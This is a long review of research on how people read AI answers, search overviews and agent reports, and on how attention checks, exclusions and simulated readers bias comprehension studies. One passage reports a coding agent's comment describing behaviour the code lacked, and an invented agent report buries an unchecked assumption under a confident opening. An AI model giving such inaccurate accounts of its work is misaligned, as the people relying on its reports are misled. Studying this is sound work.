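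### How an earlier exchange changes the reading

People often get an AI answer partway through a conversation, and what came before can change how closely they look at it. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that ask clarifying questions before answering. Each of 180 people on Prolific made three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, with a list of three requirements for each. Half received a recommendation of about 200 words immediately. The others first answered two questions about their preferences, such as whether they would install the lock themselves, and then received a recommendation based on their answers.

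Two of the three recommendations broke one of the listed requirements. One was for a lock that would take two weeks to arrive, although it had to be installed within a week.

Participants who had answered questions spent an average of 55.0 seconds reviewing each recommendation, compared with 80.7 seconds for the others. The estimated reduction was 23% in a statistical model that gave less weight to very long times. Both groups could have read everything, since 200 words in 55 seconds is about 218 words a minute, which is within the normal range for an adult reading a full text. The other group probably used some of their extra time to compare the recommendation with the requirements, so the difference is better evidence of less checking than of less reading.

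They also accepted more of the recommendations unchanged, including faulty ones. The table gives the results for recommendations that broke a requirement. Its last two columns divide the group that answered questions by whether the assistant had asked about the faulty part of the decision.

| | No questions | After questions | Fault in a part asked about | Fault elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the whole recommendation | 39% | 52% | 60% | 43% |
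| Accepted the faulty paragraph | 57% | 66% | 72% | 59% |
| Named the fault in a written request | 38% | 30% | 23% | 37% |
| Later said they had noticed it | 50% | 40% | 37% | 43% |

Between the first two columns, only the difference in accepting the whole recommendation was statistically significant. Between the last two columns, every difference was significant except the one for noticing. An assistant that asks someone how they want to install a lock may therefore make them less likely to check when it will arrive.

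Accepting a faulty recommendation does not prove that someone missed the fault. Participants accepted 24% of the faulty paragraphs in which they later said they had noticed the specific problem, and 90% of those in which they said they had only suspected one. They reported this at the end of the study, after the researchers had explained each fault, so hindsight may have inflated the number who said they had noticed. A researcher who counts accepted errors as misreadings will misclassify some people who understood the text and decided the problem didn't matter.

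In other respects the study was close to a forced-exposure panel. Participants were told to evaluate each recommendation against the requirements, which stayed on the screen beside it. They had to wait at least 20 seconds before moving on, and they could still see the recommendation while they answered. Clarifying questions reduced scrutiny even under these conditions. People at home, with no list beside the recommendation and no instruction to evaluate it, might check even less, although people spending their own money might check more.

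A panel that shows people only a finished reply leaves out the conversation that led to it. Suppose the assistant had first asked the heater's owner which room she wanted to warm and how cold it gets. She might then feel that the reply already accounts for her circumstances and give less attention to the date of manufacture. A panel that showed the same words without this exchange could underestimate how many owners miss the restriction, even if it let its members read as they liked.

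### Forgetting, trust and difficult questions

People can give wrong answers about a text for reasons unrelated to how much of it they read, such as forgetting. Forgetting cannot explain why participants accepted faulty recommendations in *Is That Clear?*, because the text was still in front of them. It also seems a minor factor in *Pushback in a Haystack*, where participants gave the second accuracy rating on the page after the reply.

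Forgetting is more plausible in *TraceMind*, where some information had been in the draft for about 20 minutes. However, when information first entered the draft did not reliably predict whether people recognised it later. But among the information people returned to, they more often recognised what they had looked at or edited near the end of the session. This could be because their memory was fresher or because they had checked the draft carefully before submitting it.

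Trust complicates *Pushback in a Haystack* more, because someone who understood the refutation but trusted her textbook over a chatbot would count as uncorrected. *TraceMind* avoids the problem by asking what the draft says. In *Is That Clear?*, general trust in the assistant did not differ significantly between the two groups, so Zheng and colleagues suggest that people did not trust the assistant more but felt the task was more settled. Yet 81% of those who answered clarifying questions agreed that being asked made them trust the final response more. The general trust scale may not have been sensitive enough to detect this, or people may not know what influenced them.

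The questions or the material may have been too hard. *Pushback in a Haystack* deliberately used statements, on subjects such as astronomy and statistics, that at least one language model had failed to reject when asked directly. Comparing ratings before and after the reply accounts for what people already knew, but not for a refutation so technical that someone could read every word without following it.

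The type of error can affect how many readers catch it. In a small pilot for *Is That Clear?*, 21 people each saw one recommendation that broke a stated requirement and another that contradicted its source. Six found the broken requirement and one found the factual error, which people could catch only by opening the source.

Researchers can find out how much difficulty contributes to poor scores by asking the same questions of people who had to read the whole text. If those people also do badly, the cause is probably the wording or the questions. If they do much better, selective reading is more likely the cause, provided that the instruction to read everything didn't also change how hard they thought.

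## How people read AI answers, search summaries and agent reports in use

Low scores on a comprehension question do not show whether people skipped the relevant line or misunderstood it. To find out, researchers have to record the reading itself. They have done this with eye trackers, screen recordings and click logs, mostly for the summaries above search results and chatbot answers, and much less for the reports that AI agents write about their own work. More detailed records tend to come from less natural settings. An eye-tracking study needs people to sit still in front of a tracker, whereas a browsing log can cover a month of ordinary use but does not show whether the person read the text.

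### Search summaries

Google puts an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above the links on many results pages. *An Eye Tracking Study* (Allawati, McKay and colleagues, 2026) recorded how 36 people in Melbourne looked at such pages. Each person did ten tasks. For each one, they read a short story that gave them a reason to search, such as wondering whether they give less to charity than the average American, and then clicked a link to a copy of the Google results page for a ready-made query. The page had the overview at the top and ten ordinary results below. People could read, scroll and open results until they felt they had what they needed.

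On average, participants looked at the overview for 27 seconds and at the ten ordinary results for 15, although the results contained nearly three times as many words. They spent about 170 milliseconds per word on the overview, compared with 100 on the first result and 34 on the ten results together.

The review by Keith Rayner and colleagues put ordinary silent reading at 200 to 400 words a minute, or 150 to 300 milliseconds per word. Those speeds include the time the eyes spend moving between words, but the 170-millisecond figure does not. Adding the movement time that Allawati and colleagues recorded brings it to about 190 milliseconds per word, or roughly 315 words a minute. The average participant therefore looked at the overview for about as long as a fairly fast reader would need to read all of it.

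It would be easy to conclude that people read the overviews in full, but the average doesn't show that. Allawati and colleagues divided the total viewing time by the number of words, without matching each look to a particular word. Very different ways of reading can produce the same figure, as these invented readers show (in milliseconds per word):

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Last quarter | Average |
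|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads steadily to the end | 170 | 170 | 170 | 170 | 170 |
| Reads the first half slowly, then stops | 340 | 340 | 0 | 0 | 170 |
| Studies the opening, skims the rest | 440 | 120 | 80 | 40 | 170 |

If the last quarter of the overview said that the advice applied only to newer heaters, the first reader would see that restriction, the second would not, and the third might see it.

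Reading times varied enough between participants to suggest that at least some of them skipped a good deal of the text. The standard deviation was 107 milliseconds per word, so someone one standard deviation below the average spent about 63 milliseconds per word. That is about 950 words a minute, and nobody reads every word that fast. Someone one standard deviation above the average spent 277 milliseconds per word, enough to read everything slowly.

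People also spent about 80% of their viewing time on the part of the page visible without scrolling, which made up 44% of the page. This figure covers the ordinary results as well as the overview, so it doesn't show how far down the overview people read. But it does suggest that many readers miss a caveat if they have to scroll to see it.

The setting was more natural than a comprehension panel, because nobody told participants to read the overview or tested them on it. But it was still artificial, because participants were given their reasons for searching, couldn't reword the query and knew that a device was tracking their eyes. The researchers left out health, medicine and politics to avoid making anyone uncomfortable, so the study provides little evidence about the searches in which a misreading would do the most harm.

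In the pilot sessions, people took longer over the tasks when the researcher stayed in the room, so in the main study the researcher left before they began. Allawati and colleagues give no figures for this effect, and some of the extra time may have been due to self-consciousness rather than closer reading. Still, it suggests that an observer can slow people down without telling them to read anything. Members of an online panel have no observer in the room, but they know that someone will look at their answers.

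For Growth Memo's *The first-ever UX Study of Google’s AI Overviews*, Kevin Indig, who writes a newsletter on search marketing, and Eric Van Buskirk recruited 69 adults in the United States through Prolific in March and April 2025. Participants used their own phones and computers rather than working in a laboratory. Each did eight live Google searches, six of them chosen because they produced an overview, while software recorded the screen and the participant thought aloud. Three coders watched the recordings and noted how far each person scrolled inside the overview. The median depth was 30%, and 86% of participants skimmed.

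The 30% median measures how far people scrolled inside the overview, not how much of it they read. Someone who never scrolled is recorded as 0% but may still have read everything visible when the page opened. Phone users scrolled further than desktop users, but this may only be because a phone shows less text at a time. The median means that half of the recorded depths were 30% or less, which doesn't establish Growth Memo's conclusion that seven in ten searchers never read past the first third of an overview.

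Some of the figures are also inconsistent. The study reported an overall average depth of 75%, but the averages for the five query types range from 34% to 54%, and an overall average can't be higher than every group's average. The coders also recorded only the parts of a page that held someone's attention for about five seconds or more, which leaves out the quickest glances. Two companies that sell search-marketing services sponsored the study, and it was not peer-reviewed. The study is reasonable evidence that many people don't go far into an overview, but the exact figure deserves little weight.

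How far people scrolled varied with the type of query. They scrolled furthest for instructions on waterproofing boots (54%) and for a health question (52%), and least for a discount code (34%). Growth Memo attributes this to how much people had to lose, but waterproofing boots involves little risk. A simpler explanation is that people need to reach the last step for the instructions to be useful. The owner of an old heater might keep reading because she has a lot to lose, but the first word already answered her yes-or-no question.

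A reader of Growth Memo asked whether the participants might have paid more attention than ordinary users would. The newsletter's reply was that the researchers had allowed for this by mixing in searches that produced no overview. That helps to hide what the study is about, but participants still knew they were being recorded and had to talk as they read. Thinking aloud may have added five to ten seconds to viewing times, by the study's own estimate.

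Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) covers 68,879 Google searches that 900 US adults made in March 2025. The participants had agreed to install an app that tracks their browsing, but nobody gave them tasks or asked what they had read, so this is the most natural evidence available on search summaries. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one.

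In Indig and Van Buskirk's study, which overlapped with the same month, people clicked through to another site in 28% of desktop searches and 38% of mobile searches without an overview. When there was an overview, 7.4% of desktop users and 19% of mobile users clicked a citation or link icon inside it. Participants in the test clicked much more often than the people Pew tracked. Part of the difference comes from the tasks, which required a final answer, and from how each study counted clicks. The difference is also consistent with people making more effort when they are taking a test.

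Participants in the eye-tracking study also mentioned checking overviews more often than Pew's users appear to check them. Of the 33 who wrote about trust and usefulness, eight mentioned a need to check what an overview said. They may have meant comparing it with the snippets under the ordinary results, which doesn't require a click.

The drop from 15% to 8% in Pew Research Center's comparison of pages without and with summaries is not a clean estimate of the summaries' effect. The tracking app recorded which pages people visited but not what was on them, so Pew ran the same searches again in April to find out which ones produced a summary. Google may have shown something different when people made the original searches in March. The two sets of searches also differed in length, since 53% of queries of ten words or more produced a summary, compared with 8% of queries of one or two words.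 Someone who types a full question may only want a quick fact and might not have clicked anything even without a summary.

The lengths of the summaries suggest that people may miss a qualifier in a different way here. The median summary in Pew's data was 67 words long, a little over half the length of the heater reply, and would take about 13 seconds to read at 300 words a minute. With a text this short, skipping words inside the summary may matter less than never opening the page behind it. Suppose a manufacturer's website says that only newer heaters are safe overnight, and the summary leaves out the word "newer". A panel that shows people only the summary would match what nearly all users see, even if it forced them to read every word. One that made them read the source page as well would give them a correction that hardly anyone gets by clicking the citation. (A few more might find it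 through an ordinary result or a later search, which Pew's figures don't capture because they cover only the next page a person visited.)

### Chat answers

In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded how people read chatbot answers outside a laboratory. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker picked a topic from a list of Wikipedia titles, asked a language model their own questions about it and read the answers, while software used their webcam to estimate where on the screen they were looking. The resulting dataset, IFLLM, covers 1,336 questions from 59 workers.

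On average, workers gave more attention to the early part of an answer than to the rest. They reached the end of short answers quickly and then went back over them. In longer answers they stayed near the beginning and moved down slowly. When two answers appeared side by side, as they did in about half of the tasks, workers looked most at the opening words of the right-hand answer and the upper middle of the left-hand one.

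Few individuals follow the average reading pattern. Most of the sample records that Chang and colleagues plot show readers jumping back and forth through the text. When the researchers grouped similar records, they found that some people read steadily to the end, some reached a certain point and then turned back, and some barely read the answer.

The share of readers in that last group, whatever it was, would probably be larger in ordinary use, because the study's design discouraged skimming. Workers had to ask at least three questions and spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation. They also had to rate every answer before asking another question, and write a short summary at the end. Ninety seconds is not long for three answers, especially since it includes typing and rating, but the minimum still rules out someone like the heater owner, who may ask one question, see "yes" and close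 the window a few seconds later.

The researchers also filtered out workers partly by how much they had read. They set minimums for the share of a worker's gaze that fell inside the answer box and the share of the answer's characters that the worker viewed. Of the 83 participants, 39 fell below at least one minimum. After checking for weak or noncommittal summaries, the researchers removed 24 workers. This filtering made sense because they were training a model to predict which answers people prefer, and a preference between two unread answers is no use for that. But it makes the data less suitable for estimating how often people skim, because the workers who read least were the most likely to be removed.

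Removing the 24 workers accounts for only a small part of the bias. They had done 9.4% of the tasks, so putting them back would raise the share of barely read answers by at most 9.4 percentage points, even if they had read nothing. Some of them may have had a poor webcam rather than poor attention. The time limit, the ratings and the summaries probably hide more skimming than the filter does, since they affected how everyone else read. The data also come mostly from a small group, as 27 workers completed 80% of the tasks.

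In the laboratory, by contrast, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, tracked the eyes of 24 people, all with at least a master's degree, who read two short answers to a question, rated each one and then chose the better. The answers averaged 58 words, short enough to read in about 12 seconds. The paper describes them as generated by a language model, but also calls the collection they came from human-generated. Participants could skip questions they felt unqualified to judge, but once they accepted one, their task was to evaluate both answers, so the instructions forced exposure to the text.

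Even so, their eyes apparently never stopped on about half of the words. The paper reports an average of 0.78 stops per word and an "omission rate" of 0.51, which seems to be the share of words without a stop. These people may still have read more than half of each answer, because readers can often recognise a short or predictable word while looking at the one next to it. If an eye tracker shows that someone's gaze passed over "from March 2023" without stopping, a researcher can't be sure that the reader missed it. To detect skimming, the researcher has to compare that reader's record with those of people who were reading the same text properly.

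In the search study, 170 milliseconds per word works out at 0.73 stops per word, based on the average stop of about 232 milliseconds in Allawati and colleagues' data. This is close to the 0.78 for people evaluating short answers in a laboratory, though the equipment and texts were different. As a group, the searchers looked at the overviews about as much as careful readers would, but the average would be the same if they had concentrated those stops in the opening lines.

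### Agent reports

An AI agent carries out tasks with many steps, such as changing a computer program or searching the scientific literature, and often ends with a report of what it did or found. Understanding the report matters a great deal because the person receiving it usually didn't watch the work and relies on the report to learn about it. There is little evidence on how much of a report people read before they accept it. Most of the evidence comes from logs of which sections people opened, surveys in which they described their own habits, and small studies of programmers.

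Agent reports are long enough that people are unlikely to read them in full. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025), which compares systems that search the web and write up the results, gives an average length of roughly 5,000 to 7,000 tokens for reports from OpenAI and Qwen, and over 9,000 for Google's Gemini. (A token is a word or part of one, and 1,000 tokens are about 750 English words.) At 300 words a minute, the shorter reports would take about 12 to 18 minutes to read and Gemini's over 22. The reports are longer than the articles that Duggan and Payne gave their skimmers. Newer systems may write shorter or longer ones.

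The most natural data come from Asta, a set of AI tools for scientific research. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) analyses logs from people who used it for their own questions. One tool writes reports in sections that users click to expand. Users skipped the introduction 43% of the time and opened sections out of order in 52.4% of reports, though reading in order was still the most common single pattern.

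People skim chat answers differently, paying most attention to the beginning, whereas a report's headings let them go straight to the part they want. Moving an important qualifier to the top of a chat answer will probably help it reach more readers, but if it is in a report's introduction, two in five may miss it. These figures are upper limits on how much people read, since someone can expand a section and only glance at its first line.

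The same logs contain some evidence that people learn to check claims. Clicks on the evidence behind a claim rose by 27% between users' first and fourth queries. But people who came back for a fourth query may have been more careful from the start, which could explain part of the increase.

Researchers have mostly studied how programmers review coding agents' work by asking them. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, 56% said they inspect diffs, which show the lines an agent has changed, and 63% said they compare the agent's output with the requirements. But 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce, and only 20% reported logging or auditing an agent's actions. These percentages don't show how much of the text each developer reads. A developer who inspects one diff in ten may count among the 56%, and people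 tend to overstate their reading.

Smaller studies suggest that people sample an agent's work instead of reading it through. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) reviews several of them. In interviews, seventeen developers said they oversaw agents by spot-checking and using rules of thumb. In another study, four software engineers became less engaged as a task went on and overlooked details of what the assistant had produced. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found in three user studies that people had trouble checking an agent's work from a basic list of its actions. A display designed to help them find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy. Asking people how well they feel they understood a report may therefore be a poor way to evaluate a new format.

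*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) tested whether people understood code they had built with AI. Those who reviewed an agent's changes file by file understood the code better than those who accepted them automatically, but they scored below the average for people who had worked with a chatbot. Users chose how to handle the agent's changes, so those who went file by file may have been more careful or more skilled to begin with. Users whose final code was shorter and had fewer comments also understood it better, which fits the idea that people understand an agent's work better when there is less to read. The study tested understanding of the code itself, not of a report about it.

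Readers can also rely on a report instead of checking the work it describes. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a case from an earlier study by Ferdowsi and colleagues, in which a programmer relied on a comment in AI-generated code that described behaviour the code did not have. The programmer may have fully understood the comment and still been deceived, in Preston and Richards's sense. Reading the comment more carefully would not have revealed the mismatch, but reading the code might have.

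The approval rate, the share of an agent's reports or changes that people accept, is the easiest figure for companies to collect, but it doesn't measure whether people read what they approve. Suppose a landlord asks an agent to check the heaters in twelve flats. The agent opens its report with "All twelve heaters are suitable for overnight use", and adds in a note near the end that it could not find the manufacture date for two of them and assumed they were new. The landlord clicks "approve". He may have read the note and decided to check those two himself, stopped after the first sentence, or approved the report just to clear it from his screen. A system that recorded only his click could not tell which of these happened.

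A reader who approves a faulty text hasn't necessarily misread it. In *Is That Clear?*, people accepted about a quarter of the faulty paragraphs in which they later said they had noticed the specific problem. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* cites Baltes and colleagues, who similarly argue that accepting an AI system's work is not a sufficient measure of trust in it. Refusals are also hard to interpret, since a developer may reject a change after reading it closely or because she can't bring herself to read it.

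### What gaze, scrolling and clicks leave unknown

All of these records measure attention indirectly, and often poorly. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a study of ten developers who used GitHub Copilot, notes that screen recordings can overstate attention when someone leaves a window open while looking elsewhere, and understate it when someone reads without touching the mouse. Chang and colleagues measured the second problem and found that the mouse followed the eyes closely in medium and long answers, because people had to scroll, but only weakly in short ones. For a 120-word reply that fits on one screen, scrolling and mouse movements would show little about whether an owner reached the date.

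Eye tracking is better at showing where people looked, but a long look can mean different things. In IFLLM, people tended to spend more time on the answers they preferred. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues found that people spent slightly longer per word on answers that earlier raters had rejected. These results are compatible, since one concerns total time and the other time per word, but they show why reading time alone can't establish whether someone approved of an answer or understood it. A long pause on "March 2023" could mean that an owner has realised her heater is too old, or that she is puzzled about why the date is there.

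Clicks are more ambiguous still. Pew found that people ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an AI summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one. Someone who stops there may have found the right answer, come away with a wrong one or given up. (Pew counted a session as over when someone left the browser for five seconds or more, so a few may only have answered a message.)

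Even if we knew exactly what people looked at, we would still be uncertain of the misled rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that every owner reads the opening "yes" in the heater reply and an eye tracker shows that 40% also look at the date restriction. If 12% of those who see both misread the reply, as do 60% of those who see only the "yes", the misled rate is about 41%. With the same eye-tracking record, the rate would be about 17% if most of those who stop at "yes" suspected that a condition followed, and only 20% of them took the "yes" to cover every unit.

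Researchers therefore need to ask people what they took from the text as well as watch them read it. People can work on a text for some time and still fail to recognise much of it, as the participants in *TraceMind* did with their own drafts. Chang and colleagues may already have a rough record of what people took away, because they asked every worker to summarise the conversation for quality control. Someone with access to the summaries and the gaze data could find answers that contained an important caveat and check whether the people who never reached it also got the point wrong in their summaries.

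## Attention checks, minimum reading times and simulated readers

Researchers who run surveys and reading experiments usually treat skimming as a fault in their data. They discourage it with questions, timers and payment rules, then exclude some of the people who skim anyway. These measures change how participants read and whose data the researchers count.

### Discouraging skimming in a study of natural reading

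This can happen even when researchers want people to read naturally. For EMTeC, their collection of eye-movement recordings, Bolliger and colleagues told participants to read each text as they would a book or a newspaper, with no time limit. But participants knew from a practice trial that a multiple-choice question would follow each text, which gave them a reason to read to the end. The researchers also introduced each text with a one-sentence header, partly so that people wouldn't start by skimming to find out what it was.

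Many people still began by looking at the middle or end of a text. Bolliger and colleagues accept that these glances might be part of how someone reads, but they removed them by hand because the glances distort the standard measures of reading time. If someone's eyes jump to the middle first, every earlier word gets a first-reading time of zero. They also published the uncorrected recordings, so other researchers can restore the glances.

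Anyone who used EMTeC to estimate how much of an AI answer people ordinarily read would therefore probably get too high a figure.

### What each check changes

Panel researchers use two kinds of check that catch different people. Instructional checks, which require a particular answer, catch people who don't read the questions. Factual questions about the text, such as which month the heater advice starts from, catch people who missed or forgot that part. To estimate how many users a reply misleads, a researcher needs participants who read the questions, but they don't all need to read the whole reply. Many people read the questions but not all of the text, like the participants in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* who passed an ordinary attention check but failed the one hidden in an explanation.

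Some instructional checks blur the distinction. Berinsky, Margolis and Sances (2015), in *Methods to Identify Inattentive Respondents*, describe screeners, which place the instruction in a paragraph that looks unnecessary. One starts with a few lines about how people make decisions, followed by an instruction to select both red and green regardless of preference, and then a question about the participant's favourite colour. Someone who skips to the question and clicks "blue" fails. In several online surveys, about 60% to 70% of participants passed, depending on the screener.

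The heater owner who stops at "yes" and the person who clicks "blue" both find the part they seem to need and ignore the rest. A screener is therefore more likely to remove natural skimmers than a plain instruction to select "Completely agree" is.

Removing the fastest participants is even riskier. At 300 words a minute, the whole heater reply takes about 24 seconds to read and its first sentence takes two. A researcher who removed everyone who spent less than ten seconds on the page, because nobody could read the whole reply that fast, would also remove the owner who reads one sentence and closes the window. She is the person most likely to believe that an old heater is safe.

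A minimum reading time keeps people who skim in the sample but changes what they do. Someone who finishes in two seconds but has to wait thirty has little else to look at, so she may read on and find the date. She may also switch to another browser tab, in which case the page timer makes her look like a careful reader.

A factual question about the text can have a similar effect if participants get another try. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) reports that Prolific requires researchers to give people a second chance after a wrong answer to a comprehension check. A second try at a question about the heater reply would send skimmers back to the line they had missed, much as the FTC's second showing does.

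Payment rules affect who takes part as well as how they read. Researchers can restrict a study to people whose earlier work was nearly always accepted, and Xu and Malkin required an approval rate above 98%. Someone who often loses payment for skimming would not see the study. The published counts for IFLLM put a limit on how much its filters could have mattered, but a researcher who recruits by approval rate never finds out how many skimmers she excluded.

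### Removing careless participants without removing skimmers

According to *Can we turn shirkers into workers?* (2016), dropping inattentive people threatens a study's external validity (how far its results apply to other people and settings), but keeping them threatens its internal validity (how well it supports conclusions about its own participants).

There is a good case for dropping some panellists, because a careless survey-taker differs from a natural skimmer. The heater owner wants something from the reply, so even if she reads only one sentence, she chooses one that seems to answer her question, and believes it. A panellist who wants only the payment may not read the reply at all, and so form no belief about what it says. If he clicks "yes" because it is the first option, the panel records a misreading that never took place.

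Berinsky and colleagues found signs of this kind of carelessness. They asked participants about several policies. On two questions, a higher answer meant a more liberal view, and on a third it meant a more conservative one. People who had failed a screener were less likely to notice the switch, so their political opinions appeared much less consistent. Some of that inconsistency may have been real, but much of it probably came from people who hadn't read the answer scale.

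The case against dropping people who fail attention checks is that they also differ in other ways from those who pass. Berinsky and colleagues found that women and older people were more likely to pay attention and black participants less likely. *The science of attention checks*, a guide from the survey company SurveyEngine, cites research by Anduiza and Galais (2016) in which people who failed a check were younger, less educated and less interested in the subject than those who passed, and in those respects more like the general population. For the heater panel, the difference in interest is partly a reason to remove them, since an owner who asks about her own heater is interested in the answer, but the differences in age and education are not.

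Removing people who fail an attention check can also make a correction look more effective than it is. Berinsky and colleagues found that experiments had stronger effects on people who passed a screener. In the heater panel, the effect might be the share of people who change their minds because of the date restriction. That share will be higher among people who read everything, so a developer who looked only at them could conclude that the restriction works well in its current position.

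Surveys may exaggerate such effects even before researchers remove any respondents. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (Fu and Li, 2024) discusses experiments in which people choose between invented options, such as two election candidates, whose features the researcher varies at random. Listing a few features concentrates attention on them, so each one tends to matter more than it would in life. Fu and Li cite a case in which voters punished corruption in a survey experiment but took no action when they received the same information about their own mayor. Those voters may have had other reasons to support a mayor they knew, so attention might not explain the whole difference.

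The exaggeration isn't inevitable. Fu and Li also discuss a survey experiment that matched real behaviour well, which they attribute mainly to people considering almost the same things in the survey as outside it. The equivalent in a comprehension panel would be participants who read roughly the same parts of the reply as owners do. A filter that keeps only the most careful readers makes that less likely.

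### How removing a fifth of a sample changes the result

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people read the heater reply as they like and then answer yes, no or not sure when asked whether it says a unit from 2021 is safe overnight. An attention check removes 200 people. Of the 800 who remain, 200 answered yes, so the researcher reports a misled rate of 25%. The accuracy of that rate depends on who the 200 people removed were.

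| The 200 people removed | Yes answers among them | Rate if everyone stays in | Rate after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All skimmed the reply but answered seriously | 120 | 32% | 25% |
| All clicked an option at random | 67 | 27% | 25% |
| 100 skimmers and 100 random clickers | 93 | 29% | 25% |

If all 200 were skimmers, removing them hides more than a third of the misled readers. If all 200 clicked at random, removing them is correct, though keeping them would have raised the rate by only about two percentage points. In the mixed case, the researcher should ideally remove the clickers and keep the skimmers. That leaves 260 yes answers from 900 people, or 29%, the same rate as if she had removed nobody.

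Keeping everyone is a worse policy when few genuine readers misread the text. If only 5% of the 800 had answered yes, the 200 random clickers would have raised the overall rate to about 11%. A control group corrects most of this inflation, but the random clickers also shrink the difference between the groups. If no genuine reader in the control group answered yes, that difference would be 4 percentage points instead of 5, because a fifth of each group clicked at random.

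Berinsky and colleagues recommend reporting results for both attentive and inattentive participants. In a comprehension panel, this would let others see how much the exclusions could affect the result. If a researcher removed 200 of 1,000 participants and reported only that 25% of the rest answered yes, the share of all 1,000 who answered yes could be anything from 20% to 40%.

### Checks that come after the text

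Dropping people causes a further problem when a panel compares two versions of a text and the check comes after people have read one of them. Suppose a developer moves the date restriction into the first sentence of the heater reply and randomly assigns 1,000 people to each version. In both groups, half read everything and half read only the first sentence. With the late restriction, 12% of the careful readers and 60% of the skimmers misread the reply, or 36% overall. With the early restriction, 12% and 20% misread it, or 16% overall, so the new layout cuts misreading by 20 percentage points.

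The developer then asks which date the reply mentioned and drops everyone who doesn't know. In the group with the late restriction, this removes all the skimmers, and the rate among the remaining careful readers is 12%. In the other group everyone has seen the date, so everyone stays and the rate is still 16%, which makes the better layout appear to mislead more people.

Dropping readers who fail a check can undo the comparability that random assignment gave the two groups. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, write that social scientists commonly do this, presumably to focus on subjects who understood the material, and that it can cause serious bias. They recommend focusing on the results for all subjects.

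They also calculate upper and lower limits for the results among people who would have passed the check whichever version they saw. In the heater example these are the careful readers, and both layouts mislead 12% of them. Even a perfect estimate for this group would miss the benefit of moving the date, because only the skimmers benefit.

A factual question can be a poor test of whether someone read the text. If the developer had asked whether the reply treated old and new heaters differently, someone who already believed that old heaters are dangerous might have answered correctly without reaching the restriction. Dropping everyone who answered incorrectly would then have removed people with other beliefs about heaters, who were the most likely to be misled.

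Researchers can avoid the bias by measuring attention before anyone sees the test text. One method is a mock vignette, a short passage that resembles the main text but is unrelated to the experiment. Everyone reads the same passage, then answers factual questions about it on a separate page without being able to go back. The researcher randomly assigns the versions of the test text afterward, so they can't affect the attention scores. In opinion experiments, effects tend to be larger among people who answer more of the mock questions correctly.

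In the heater panel, these scores would let the developer compare the layouts separately for more and less attentive people without dropping anyone. But people who have just answered questions about one passage will expect questions about the next, so a mock vignette placed just before a test of natural reading could turn some of the skimmers into careful readers. Mock vignettes don't seem to change the average results of opinion experiments much, but those experiments measure what people think about a policy, not whether they reached a particular line. A researcher could reduce the risk by measuring attention in a separate session some days earlier, although attention also varies from day to day.

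### Panellists who ask a language model

Some participants avoid reading by giving the survey to a chatbot. To find out how many, Xu and Malkin ran a survey about drones and privacy with 250 people in July and August 2025. They recorded keystrokes, copying and pasting. They suspected AI use if a participant copied text from the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted something into every open question, or said they had used AI.

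On the same five-minute survey, Xu and Malkin suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk of using AI. The Prolific figure is four people out of 50, so the share among similar participants could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. The method detects only people who used AI for typed answers, so it would miss someone who showed a chatbot a screenshot of the heater reply and clicked the option it recommended.

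A panellist who consults a chatbot reports answers that a language model generated from the whole text. Suppose the true misled rate under natural reading is 41%, as in the earlier invented example. The measured rate would fall to about 38% if 8% of the panel consulted a chatbot that always answered correctly, and to about 7% if 83.7% did.

Xu and Malkin's own results do not follow this pattern. Their survey included a multiple-choice question about an explanatory paragraph, and 67.4% of the suspected AI users answered it correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others. All three chatbots the researchers tried got it right. Xu and Malkin suggest that people used AI for the typed answers and carelessly clicked through the multiple-choice questions. Differences between the two survey platforms may also explain some of the gap, since the percentages imply that 41 of the 46 suspected users were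 on Mechanical Turk, where there were other signs of poor data.

The typed answers could distort a comprehension panel more. When asked how drone operators should handle their data, suspected AI users mentioned a median of four themes, compared with one for everyone else. A researcher counting how many people mentioned March 2023 in an open answer might credit some of them with noticing a date they never saw.

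Removing fast participants does not solve this problem. The suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes to complete the survey and the others about six, though the difference was not statistically significant. A minimum time could exclude the owner who stops reading at "yes" and keep someone who copied the whole reply into a chatbot.

Asking people not to use AI is a better precaution for a panel that wants natural reading, because it doesn't pressure them to read more of the text. Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants not to use AI and suspected none of them of using it, although the drop from four suspected users to none may have been chance. Disabling copy and paste worked less well. When they tried it on Mechanical Turk, 29.4% of participants gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about combining personal data.

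In February 2026, Xu and Malkin also tested AI agents that can fill in web forms by themselves. Google's Gemini refused every survey. Anthropic's Claude completed some surveys but refused all 30 times when the survey included a request for human answers. Perplexity's agent completed 7 of 30 with the same request. Newer agents may behave differently, and people trying to get around such a request can write more careful instructions than the researchers did.

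### Simulated readers

A developer could replace the panellists with simulated respondents, which are language models prompted to answer survey questions as human readers would. This is an extreme form of forced exposure because the model receives the whole heater reply as input, including the text after "yes" that a skimming owner might miss, and still has it when producing an answer. A thousand simulated owners would probably produce a misled rate close to zero, below the 12% in the invented forced panel.

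The thousand answers would also be less varied than those of a thousand people. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI users typed answers that were more alike, in wording and in meaning, than other people's. This is a serious drawback when the goal is to find the minority who misunderstand a text. Running the model more times would make the estimate look more precise without adding the kinds of reader the model leaves out.

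A model told to skim still has the date in its input. It may produce plausible mistakes, but they would be its prediction of what a skimmer gets wrong. A developer would need to know how often real skimmers make the same mistakes to trust that prediction.

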